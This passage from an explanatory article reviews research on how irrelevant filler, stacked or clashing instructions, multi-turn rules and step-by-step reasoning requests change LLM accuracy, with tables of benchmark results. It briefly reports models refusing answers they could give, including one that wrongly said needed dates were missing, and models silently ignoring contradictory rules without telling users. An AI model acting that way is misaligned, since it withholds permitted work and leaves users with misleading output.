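The researchers also tried a remedy in which they asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Shortening the prompt doesn't account for all of the gain, since the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question-answering tasks from *RULER* (2024),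 a set of long-input tests. The remedy works only if the model copies the right passages. Small open models often failed to do so on the *RULER* tasks, and then the extra step made their answers worse.

### Competition for attention

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length was the cause. The argument starts from the way a transformer distributes attention. The model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

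a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + sum of e^(s_j) over all other tokens)

where s\* is the score of the evidence and s_j is the score of another token. Suppose that e^(s\*) is 1,000 and that each neutral token contributes 0.01. Then 32,000 neutral tokens add only 320, and the evidence keeps 76% of the attention. One rival that scores as high as the evidence adds 1,000 by itself and reduces that share to 43%. Length still counts in this formula, but it would take 100,000 such neutral tokens to match one rival.

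To test the idea, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same form with other codes. Its length and the position of the hidden statement stayed the same, so only its content differed.

Neutral text did almost no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small chat model, gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time at 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu tested the other four models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, at shorter lengths. Their accuracy with neutral text was also high, except that one fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

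Attention predicted these failures much better than length did. Across 126,473 trials, a measure based on the evidence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Liu observed attention without changing it, so these figures don't prove that losing attention caused the errors.

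The competing statements lowered accuracy mainly when they gave a different code for the same noun, so that the prompt contained two or more codes for the river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 25% to 52% when there was at least one such contradiction and 97% to 100% when there was none. Statements about other nouns made little difference. Nothing in the prompt marks which of the contradictory codes is correct, so even a perfect reader could only guess. At 32,000 tokens, the average prompt contained about 50 rival codes. The low scores therefore reflect the contradictions in the prompts more than a model's ability to pick out the right statement from similar ones.

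The criticism of masking is stronger. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 98% of the time when it could attend to a filler of random numbers, and 52% of the time when the same filler was masked. Masked text should not distract a model more than visible text. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking creates in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training. When Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, two other models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. So the losses that Du and colleagues measured are real, but the gap may cause them, rather than the length itself.

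Whitespace may be a poor control as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with whitespace. Thousands of blank spaces are unusual input, so a model may handle them badly for reasons that have little to do with length.

That still leaves the losses with ordinary essays to explain. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 21 points on MMLU with essays at 7,500 tokens, even though essays don't contradict an exam question. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly at 7,500 tokens. Testing the same models on the same questions, once with 30,000 tokens of essays and once with 30,000 tokens of neutral text, would help to resolve the disagreement. For now, length seems nearly harmless when a model only has to look something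 up, at least in Liu's simple task. Liu accepts that it may still do harm when the model has to reason.

The content of filler can affect scores even when it contains no competing answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tests models on spelling questions with up to 100 options. To check whether prompt length explained the falling scores, the researchers padded the prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The extra length did not hurt models in general, but some did much worse when the padding was in English.

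### How irrelevant text shortens reasoning

A long prompt may also harm a reasoning model's performance by changing how long the model thinks. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a problem and labelled them as old data. The problem was complete, and the plays contained nothing that could be mistaken for an answer. The table shows the results for 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

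| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

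All five models reasoned less and scored lower, though Gemini's drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, and its reasoning shrank to about a third of its previous length. Gemini's accuracy on the same questions didn't change.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini answered a GPQA question after an unrelated one in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. When the researchers ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, while the reasoning missing from easy problems was mostly unnecessary.

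Accuracy on code fell only slightly in this experiment. On LiveCodeBench, with shorter filler than in the mathematics test, Qwen3.5-27B reasoned 24% less and its accuracy fell from 87% to 85%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning fell by 33% and accuracy from 89% to 88%. An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation lowered both models' accuracy more, by 6 points. These drops are far smaller than those of Llama and Mistral on HumanEval, but the models, problems and prompt layouts all differ.

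The reduction comes mostly at the end of the reasoning. With Qwen3-32B on an easier mathematics test, irrelevant text shortened the part before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it, where a model usually checks its work, by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took almost finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less than half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference.

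Making the models check their work again recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that the models had written after the Shakespeare text. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 69.3% with the text removed, compared with its original 74.5%. A prompt that demanded maximum effort raised Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b, and all three models still reasoned much less than they did without the Shakespeare text.

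A training experiment gave clearer evidence that short reasoning isn't the whole problem. The researchers further trained a version of Olmo 3, a small open model, on examples that included irrelevant text. After this training, adding 32,000 tokens of filler barely changed the length of the model's reasoning but still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the training, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.4%.

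Some distractors lengthen reasoning instead of shortening it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, as distractors became more similar to the question. Making the distractors longer did not lengthen the reasoning. One plausible explanation is that models spend tokens checking text that might be relevant but can dismiss Shakespeare at once. However, a shared subject isn't enough to lengthen reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the two models they tested reasoned slightly less than they had with Shakespeare.

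### Do chat models and newer models cope better?

The results so far come mostly from chat and reasoning models, some of which seem much less robust than others. Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only whitespace as filler. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of whitespace.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
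| VarSum | 0.0 | −4.8 (doubtful) | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| MMLU | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

The Claude column should be read with caution. The paper prints identical figures for VarSum and HumanEval at every length, so one row is probably a copying error. The VarSum row seems to be the wrong one, because the figures fit a test of 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, and every other VarSum score is a whole percentage. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.7 in its text and Claude 3.5 in its table.

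The fall of 67.6 points on MMLU would leave Claude with 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that had only become worse at the questions would not score that low. More likely, Claude often failed to give an option number that the scoring program could read, perhaps because it commented on the blank space. The result shows that some chat models can react badly to an odd prompt, which is different from losing the ability to answer.

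We also cannot tell from these figures whether chat training makes a model less robust, because all the models in the study had it. Base models decline too. In *RULER*, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 91.6% at 4,000 tokens and 77.2% at 32,000, the longest input it officially supports. The base version of Jamba, which supports 256,000 tokens, fell from 81.2% at 4,000 tokens to 51.4% at 128,000. The chat version of Llama-2-7B retrieved information better than its base version at 4,000 tokens (96.9% against 90.9%), but that is the longest input the model accepts, so we cannot compare how the two versions decline.

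Rodionov and colleagues came closer to showing the effect of training by comparing the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 with three stages of its reasoning version. When irrelevant text came before the problem, the chat version lost 1.4 points on a mathematics test and wrote longer answers than it did without that text. The reasoning version lost 3.1 points after its first stage of training and 2.0 after its last, and wrote less at every stage. The shortening therefore seems to begin with training for reasoning. The score losses differ by only a point or two, which is too little to rank the versions with confidence.

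Newer models are often more robust, but there are exceptions. *Eureka* (2024) reran the problems of Levy and colleagues on later models. All of them still scored lower on longer prompts, though Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o lost the least. In 2025, Chroma asked models about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below older Claude models. The two newer models more often declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't include the dates it needed, although they were there. Counting refusals as errors can make a more cautious model look less capable.

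Differences in model size can also hide the effect of a model's age. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and the newer but smaller Qwen3-4B. On the test by Modarressi and colleagues, the older model's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and the newer model's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an easier question-answering task, both lost about 15 points between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens.

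Shortening the prompt may not help a strong model on an easy task. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested Claude Opus on questions about facts scattered through long filler. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Opus answered 95% to 100% of the easiest questions correctly. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length while keeping the needed facts left accuracy at 95%, but cutting it without regard to content reduced accuracy to 30%. On the hardest of the three question types, Opus scored close to zero with the same amount of filler. Across all tasks and lengths, the effect of removing filler while keeping the facts ranged from a 5-point loss in accuracy to a 20-point gain.

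## Which combinations of instructions do models fail to keep?

Two prompts with the same length and the same number of instructions can differ greatly in difficulty, because some instructions get in each other's way. The following prompt has only five rules:

*Should a small café open on Sundays? Use exactly five bullet points. Include an "Assumptions" section with at least two items. Don't use the word "however". If you recommend opening, suggest a trial period. Finish with the line "Check this with your accountant." Also, work out the weekly wage bill for two people who each work six hours at £13 an hour.*

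The ban on "however" is easy to combine with the other rules, but those are harder to keep together. A model that writes five bullet points of advice and then lists two assumptions as bullet points has seven, which breaks the first rule. The rule about the trial period depends on a condition that the model settles only as it answers. The closing line has to come last, but the prompt asks for a calculation after it. The model also has to get the calculation right while keeping to the format.

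### Pairs of rules that clash

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, August 2026) looked for clashes among 22 rules about format, length, wording and required sections, all of which a program can check. The researchers added between 1 and 20 of these rules, chosen at random, to requests for advice. The table gives the per-instruction rate, with each figure averaged over about 300 answers.

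| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

No model could have scored 100% on the longest lists, because the researchers left in rules that contradict each other. Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 are contradictory. The rule requiring valid JSON, a strict data format, conflicts with nine others, including every rule that requires a heading. An answer can therefore follow at most 16 to 18 of 20 rules (80% to 90%), depending on which two of the 22 rules the list leaves out. The models scored far below this maximum.

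Anand and Chattaraj then tested every pair separately. They compared how often a model followed both rules with the product of its success rates on each rule alone. Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points and always included an assumptions section when given either rule alone. It never did both when given the two together, although three bullet points of advice and two of assumptions would have satisfied both rules. It also always kept to 50 words and always included a "Reasoning" heading when given either of those rules alone, but did both in only 40% of answers when given the pair.

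Sonnet had 26 clashes of this kind among the 216 pairs that an answer could satisfy, or 12%. That share is uncertain, since the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't include it. Sonnet also had 42 pairs in which the instructions helped each other. These often involved a rule to name at least two sources, perhaps because a required section gives the model somewhere to put them.

Anand and Chattaraj argue that these clashes cause the overall decline, and some individual answers fit that explanation. In one, GPT-5-mini was given eight rules, returned valid JSON, and broke four of the others. Two of those four were impossible to follow in JSON, but the model could have kept the other two. For example, a line break after the opening bracket would have made the first line short enough to pass as a title.

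But GPT-5-mini, whose score fell furthest, had the fewest clashing pairs of the three models. The pattern of clashes was also only weakly correlated between models (0.23 to 0.28). Clashing pairs therefore explain particular failures better than they explain why one model does worse than another. This may be because the number of rules broken in a clash depends on which rule the model gives up, since keeping JSON can break nine rules and dropping it breaks only one.

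These results show where the p^n calculation goes wrong when p comes from rules tested one at a time. It predicts that Sonnet will always follow both the instruction for five bullet points and the one for an assumptions section, but Sonnet never did. If a prompt contains a contradiction, the all-instructions rate is zero however reliable the model is. The calculation predicts too low a rate when instructions make each other easier to follow. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, but only after software had rejected every combination that no text could satisfy. Someone who adds a rule to a system prompt whenever a problem comes up has no software checking for such combinations.

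### Contradictions that models notice but don't mention

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask which rule to follow when two rules contradict each other. They took 100 detailed requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added rules that contradicted existing ones. One request asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten.

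The stronger models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether a prompt contained a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. Yet when it received prompts with one or two contradictions as ordinary requests, it told the user about the problem only 45% of the time. GPT-4o wrote an answer without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. The user then gets a fluent text that breaks one of the rules, with no indication that the rules conflicted.

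When two rules conflicted, models were more likely to follow the later one. A developer who adds a rule to the end of an old prompt may therefore unknowingly cause the model to ignore an earlier one.

He and colleagues also tried telling models to check for contradictions first and ask for clarification. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of contradictory prompts, up from 1%, but also on 40% of prompts that had no contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked unnecessarily on 28% of the prompts without a contradiction. For a prompt that many users share, it makes more sense to run such a check once, before release, than to have the model do it in every conversation.

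### Having a model rewrite the rules

Anand and Chattaraj tested a one-off remedy of this kind by having Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of rules before another model used it. Sonnet could not remove any rules, but it grouped them by type, merged those that overlapped, stated which rule took priority in a conflict, and ended with a request to verify every item.

Across lists of 8 to 20 rules, the rewrite raised the per-instruction rate by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's own rate fell by 1.2 points, which is consistent with no effect. The researchers also tested two controls, one that only padded the original list with extra tokens and one that only reordered it. The next table gives the results with 20 rules.

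| Version of the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Padded | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Reordered | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Padding and reordering the list barely helped GPT-5-mini, so its gain came from the rewriting itself. Sonnet did best with the original list, and padding or reordering it lowered Sonnet's score by 12 to 14 points. Strong models may not need this rewrite, but the layout of the rules can still affect how well they do.

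A smaller run with nine models, also with 20 rules, showed a similar pattern. The rewrite raised Claude Haiku's score by 9 points and GPT-5.5's by 4, but lowered Claude Opus's by 2 and Gemini Pro's by 1. Anand and Chattaraj did not test a well-written prompt, so these results don't show that a model rewrites prompts better than a careful person. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of its 20 rules.

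### Format rules alongside a second task

A model can also fail to follow a single rule because it is doing another task at the same time. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares this with prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People forget to do such things more often when they are busy.

Mittal took 90 IFEval prompts, each with a writing task and a format rule, and added a second task. The study covers more than 8,000 prompts and three models. The table shows how often each model still followed the format rule.

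| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| A trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| A news article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The fall is 2% to 21% in the paper's abstract, but 1 to 20 percentage points in its detailed results. Compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, and the other two models' rates fell by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast fits Mittal's explanation. A ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a required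 ending matters once, hundreds of tokens after the model read the instruction.

Some of these failures look more like misunderstandings of what the rule covered. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. The checker counted this as a failure because the whole reply didn't end with "Peace!", but many people would have read the rule as applying only to the rap. Another reply listed three dog names as bullet points, as the prompt asked, but failed because the model used more bullet points in its arithmetic.

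Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had done the second task correctly. In 169 of them, by the paper's own categories, the model had followed the rule in one part of the reply but not in another. A prompt that says exactly what each rule applies to would prevent some of the failures that Mittal calls forgetting. In other cases, what the rule applied to was already clear. For example, a ban on commas "in your response" covers the arithmetic too.

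### How much does a reminder help?

In a second version of the experiment, Mittal put the format rule at the top under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Every model then followed the rule 90% to 100% of the time, whatever the second task was.

The reminder can't account for all of the improvement, because this version also left out the original writing task. The model had one task instead of two, so it was clear which part of the reply the rule covered. With one arithmetic problem, the average reply fell from 624 tokens to 317.

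A further experiment gives a fairer estimate because the two versions of each prompt differed only in the reminder. The prompts combined one to five format rules with up to three arithmetic problems. On average, the reminder raised the all-instructions rate by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In individual settings, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 30, but each setting had only ten prompts, so much of that spread may be due to chance. A closing reminder adds a dozen tokens and probably helps a little, but it shouldn't be the only protection for an important rule.

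### When a format rule spoils the task

Format rules can also make models less accurate on the task itself. In Mittal's study, adding a format rule to a prompt with one GSM8K arithmetic problem lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. DeepSeek lost 3 points on the same comparison and Llama lost 11. The study's most striking figure, a drop from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, compares one problem without a format rule to three problems with one.

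Even the 27% on three problems is puzzling, because o4-mini scored 54% on five, which should be harder. The checker took the last number in the reply as the answer, so it would have counted a reply that ended with some other number as an arithmetic error. The rule probably did some harm, but much less than the headline result implies.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a better-controlled test. For each problem that a model had solved, they derived five rules from its correct answer, covering things like length, keywords and method. They then added these rules to the prompt and ran the model again. The model had already solved the problem while meeting these rules, so adding them should have made no difference.

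Accuracy still fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the coding problems and 85% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini still solved 94% of the mathematics problems but only 51% of the coding problems. Some failures came from faulty reasoning, while in others the model found the right solution but left out a unit or an edge case. Qi and colleagues also found that models directed more of their attention to the rules in failed mathematics answers, especially towards the end.

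Simply changing the prompt caused part of the loss. As a control, the researchers reworded mathematics problems at greater length without adding any rules. Six models lost 2 to 7 points on the reworded problems and 9 to 14 points with the five rules. For five of the six, the loss from rewording alone was about half the loss with the rules, or more. The researchers call the loss from rewording negligible, but it means the rules themselves probably caused only about half of the loss in mathematics. There was no such control for code, where the losses were largest.

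### Repairing the café prompt

The café prompt has the same faults as many of these failures, and a few changes remove them:

*First, work out the weekly wage bill for two people who each work six hours at £13 an hour. Then advise a small café on whether to open on Sundays. Write three bullet points of advice, then an "Assumptions" section with two more, and use no other bullet points. If you recommend opening, make one of the three a trial period. Don't use the word "however" anywhere. End the whole reply with the line "Check this with your accountant."*

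| Problem in the first version | Change |
|---|---|
| Five bullet points and a list of assumptions can add up to seven | The prompt divides the five into three and two |
| The closing line could belong to the advice or to the whole reply | The prompt names the whole reply |
| A calculation comes after the rule about the ending | The calculation comes first, so nothing has to follow the closing line |
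| The condition stands apart from the format it affects | The prompt says where the trial period goes |

All five rules remain, but the right first change depends on what the author wanted. An author who wanted five separate pieces of advice would instead need to raise the total to seven. A rewriting model can't determine which the author wanted, so the author has to decide. Sending the wage calculation (£156) as a separate request would also keep it from interfering with the format rules. Measuring how much these changes help a particular model would require running both versions many times.

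### Rules spread over a conversation

In a chat, users often add rules one at a time, and the model has to keep following them as the subject changes. *MMMT-IF* (2024) tested this by asking models questions about images over as many as 20 turns and adding new format rules between the questions. Three leading models followed an average of 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the rate by 22 points, so a large part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation.

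The other test, Multi-IF, extended IFEval prompts to three turns and added a new rule at each later turn. According to Kutomanov, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, and models increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier.

The more recent *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly open ones, in conversations of 50 turns. The rules, such as a ban on pronouns, came from real chats. A language model judged each reply, which counted as correct only if it followed every rule then in force.

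| How the rules arrived | Average fall in accuracy, first turn to last |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% figure overstates the effect of adding rules gradually, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But even among conversations with the same three rules in force, accuracy was lower when the rules had been added one at a time. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its initial level, though it then fell faster than before. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, fell 25% when all three rules were given at the start and 40% when they were added one at a time.

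Some models may no longer have had the early rules in their input, because the researchers cut off the start of any conversation that outgrew a model's context window. This truncation can't explain the fall in the random mixture, where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old.

The newest results seem to contradict these. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The number of rules mattered instead. Each program-checked task has only one to three rules, but they are hard, and the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in only 48.4% of tasks.

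Ten turns may be too few for the decline to show. The two tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In *ComplexIF*, a strong model wrote them in advance, and the tested model wrote only the last one. In *SEQUOR*, each model continued from its own replies, so a reply that broke a rule at turn 10 became a bad example for turn 11. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes errors compounding in this way in an earlier test called MT-Eval.

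*ComplexIF* also shows how the choice of tasks affects whether models appear to follow each rule independently. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three rules as with one. For a model that follows one rule 41% of the time, that is about 14%, twice the 7% expected if the rules were independent (0.41^3). This is probably because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which removes many combinations of rules that clash.

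### Prompts from real agents

Prompts for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, combine most of these difficulties. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs system prompts from 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests. Its 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. Programs and GPT-4o checked the answers of 15 models in May 2025.

The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, followed 59.8% of the individual rules, and no model followed every rule in more than 27.2% of prompts. Models followed 46% to 60% of the rules stated outright without a condition, but only 24% to 42% of the conditional rules whose condition had been met. A model can fail a conditional rule by not noticing that the condition applies or by not doing what the rule requires. Models also followed only 40% to 46% of the rules about how to use tools.

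If o1-mini's failures on the roughly 12 rules in each of these prompts had been independent, it would have followed every rule in about 0.2% of prompts. It did so in 26.9%, so the failures must have been concentrated in some prompts, with few or none in others. A developer can't tell from the average whether their own prompt will cause many failures, so they have to test it.

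## When does asking for step-by-step reasoning make answers worse?

Asking a model to think step by step makes it less accurate or worse at following instructions on some tasks. Developers often add this request when a prompt produces mistakes. It seems reasonable to expect it to help, since in 2022 such a request nearly quadrupled one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and a model might follow its instructions better if it goes through them first.

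The evidence covers both the chain of thought that a prompt requests and the reasoning that a reasoning model is trained to write without being asked. Trained reasoning usually appears in a separate block that software can hide or delete, and some models have a switch for it. In Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, the software turns reasoning off by starting the reply with an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the model was trained to answer directly after such a block.

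Models may also reason when the prompt doesn't request it and no reasoning mode is on. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no reasoning mode, yet *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that it wrote 9,932 tokens on average for problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), several models with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum still reasoned in their visible replies. A comparison of answers with and without reasoning can therefore show little difference because the model reasoned both times.

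### Tasks where thinking also hurts people

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thoughts into words. In one well-known experiment, volunteers who described a face were then worse at recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks of this kind from psychology and gave them to leading models of the time, with and without a request to reason. Three of the tasks produced clear losses:

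- In the grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must say whether a new string follows them too. The wrong strings differ from a valid one by a single letter.
- In the face task, the model must find the same person among five pictures, all of which fit the same description of age, hair and so on.
- In the vehicle task, the model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, learns after each guess whether it was right, and goes through the list again until it makes no mistakes or has had 15 rounds.

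| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

Each cell gives the result for a direct answer and then the result with a request to reason.

The vehicle task shows most clearly why reasoning first made answers worse. One feature predicted the right group for eight vehicles out of ten, but each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could look up the right answer in the record of earlier rounds. GPT-4o had every vehicle right by the second or third round when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 rounds, the score it would get by relying on that one feature. Firmly instructing the model to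 match licence plates removed the loss. The model could still do the lookup, but the request to reason had led it to search for a general rule instead.

The study's most quoted figure is a drop of 36.3 percentage points on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o on a subset of the problems to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points is better evidence because it involves only one model.

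The other three tasks gave mixed results. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the same set fell by 5 percentage points. On a puzzle about tilting cups of water, no model's accuracy changed significantly. The third task was choosing between flats. People choose badly when they deliberate over flats with too many features to remember, but a model can reread the list. When one flat was clearly the best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 43% to 20% because it often gave no answer after its reasoning.

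The comparison with people can suggest where reasoning might do harm, but it can't replace a test. To check how well this approach works, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of answers with and without reasoning. No sample had a larger average loss from reasoning than their own 50 results. But those 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be.

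### Higher averages, fewer certain answers

Asking a model to reason can raise its average score and still make it less dependable. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond using three prompts. One prompt called for an answer "without any explanation or thinking", another added "Think step by step", and the third added nothing. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so the researchers could measure both its average score and how many questions it always got right.

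Chat models had higher average scores when asked to reason step by step than when told to answer directly. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, could be due to chance. However, the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times fell for three of the five chat models, including a drop of 17.2 points, or 34 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o.

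Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. Suppose a model is asked an easy question and a hard one 25 times each. Answering directly, it gets the easy one right all 25 times and the hard one right 5 times, for an average of 60%. If reasoning changes these to 24 and 15, the average rises to 78%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time.

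A perfect score is a strict standard, since a model that is right 99% of the time gets 25 right answers in a row only 78% of the time. A few scattered errors can therefore cause a large fall in perfect scores. A student who wants help with hard problems still gains from the higher average, but a company that runs the same easy check thousands of times a day may prefer the direct answer.

The gains also look larger than most users would see, because "Think step by step" was compared with a prompt that demanded a direct answer. Many of the chat models wrote out some reasoning when the prompt didn't ask for either, so part of the gain came from restoring reasoning that the demand for a direct answer had prevented.

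Asking reasoning models to reason step by step changed their average scores only slightly. The average rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of questions with perfect scores also fell by 13.1 points. The request made the models take 20% to 80% longer to answer. All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

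### Requested reasoning and broken instructions

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench, and found that asking the models to reason usually made compliance worse. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts whose requirements depend on one another, so failing one can automatically fail those that build on it. An instruction such as "use no commas" needs little working out, only steady attention while the model writes, whereas reasoning may help a model find the one right answer to a GPQA-Diamond question.

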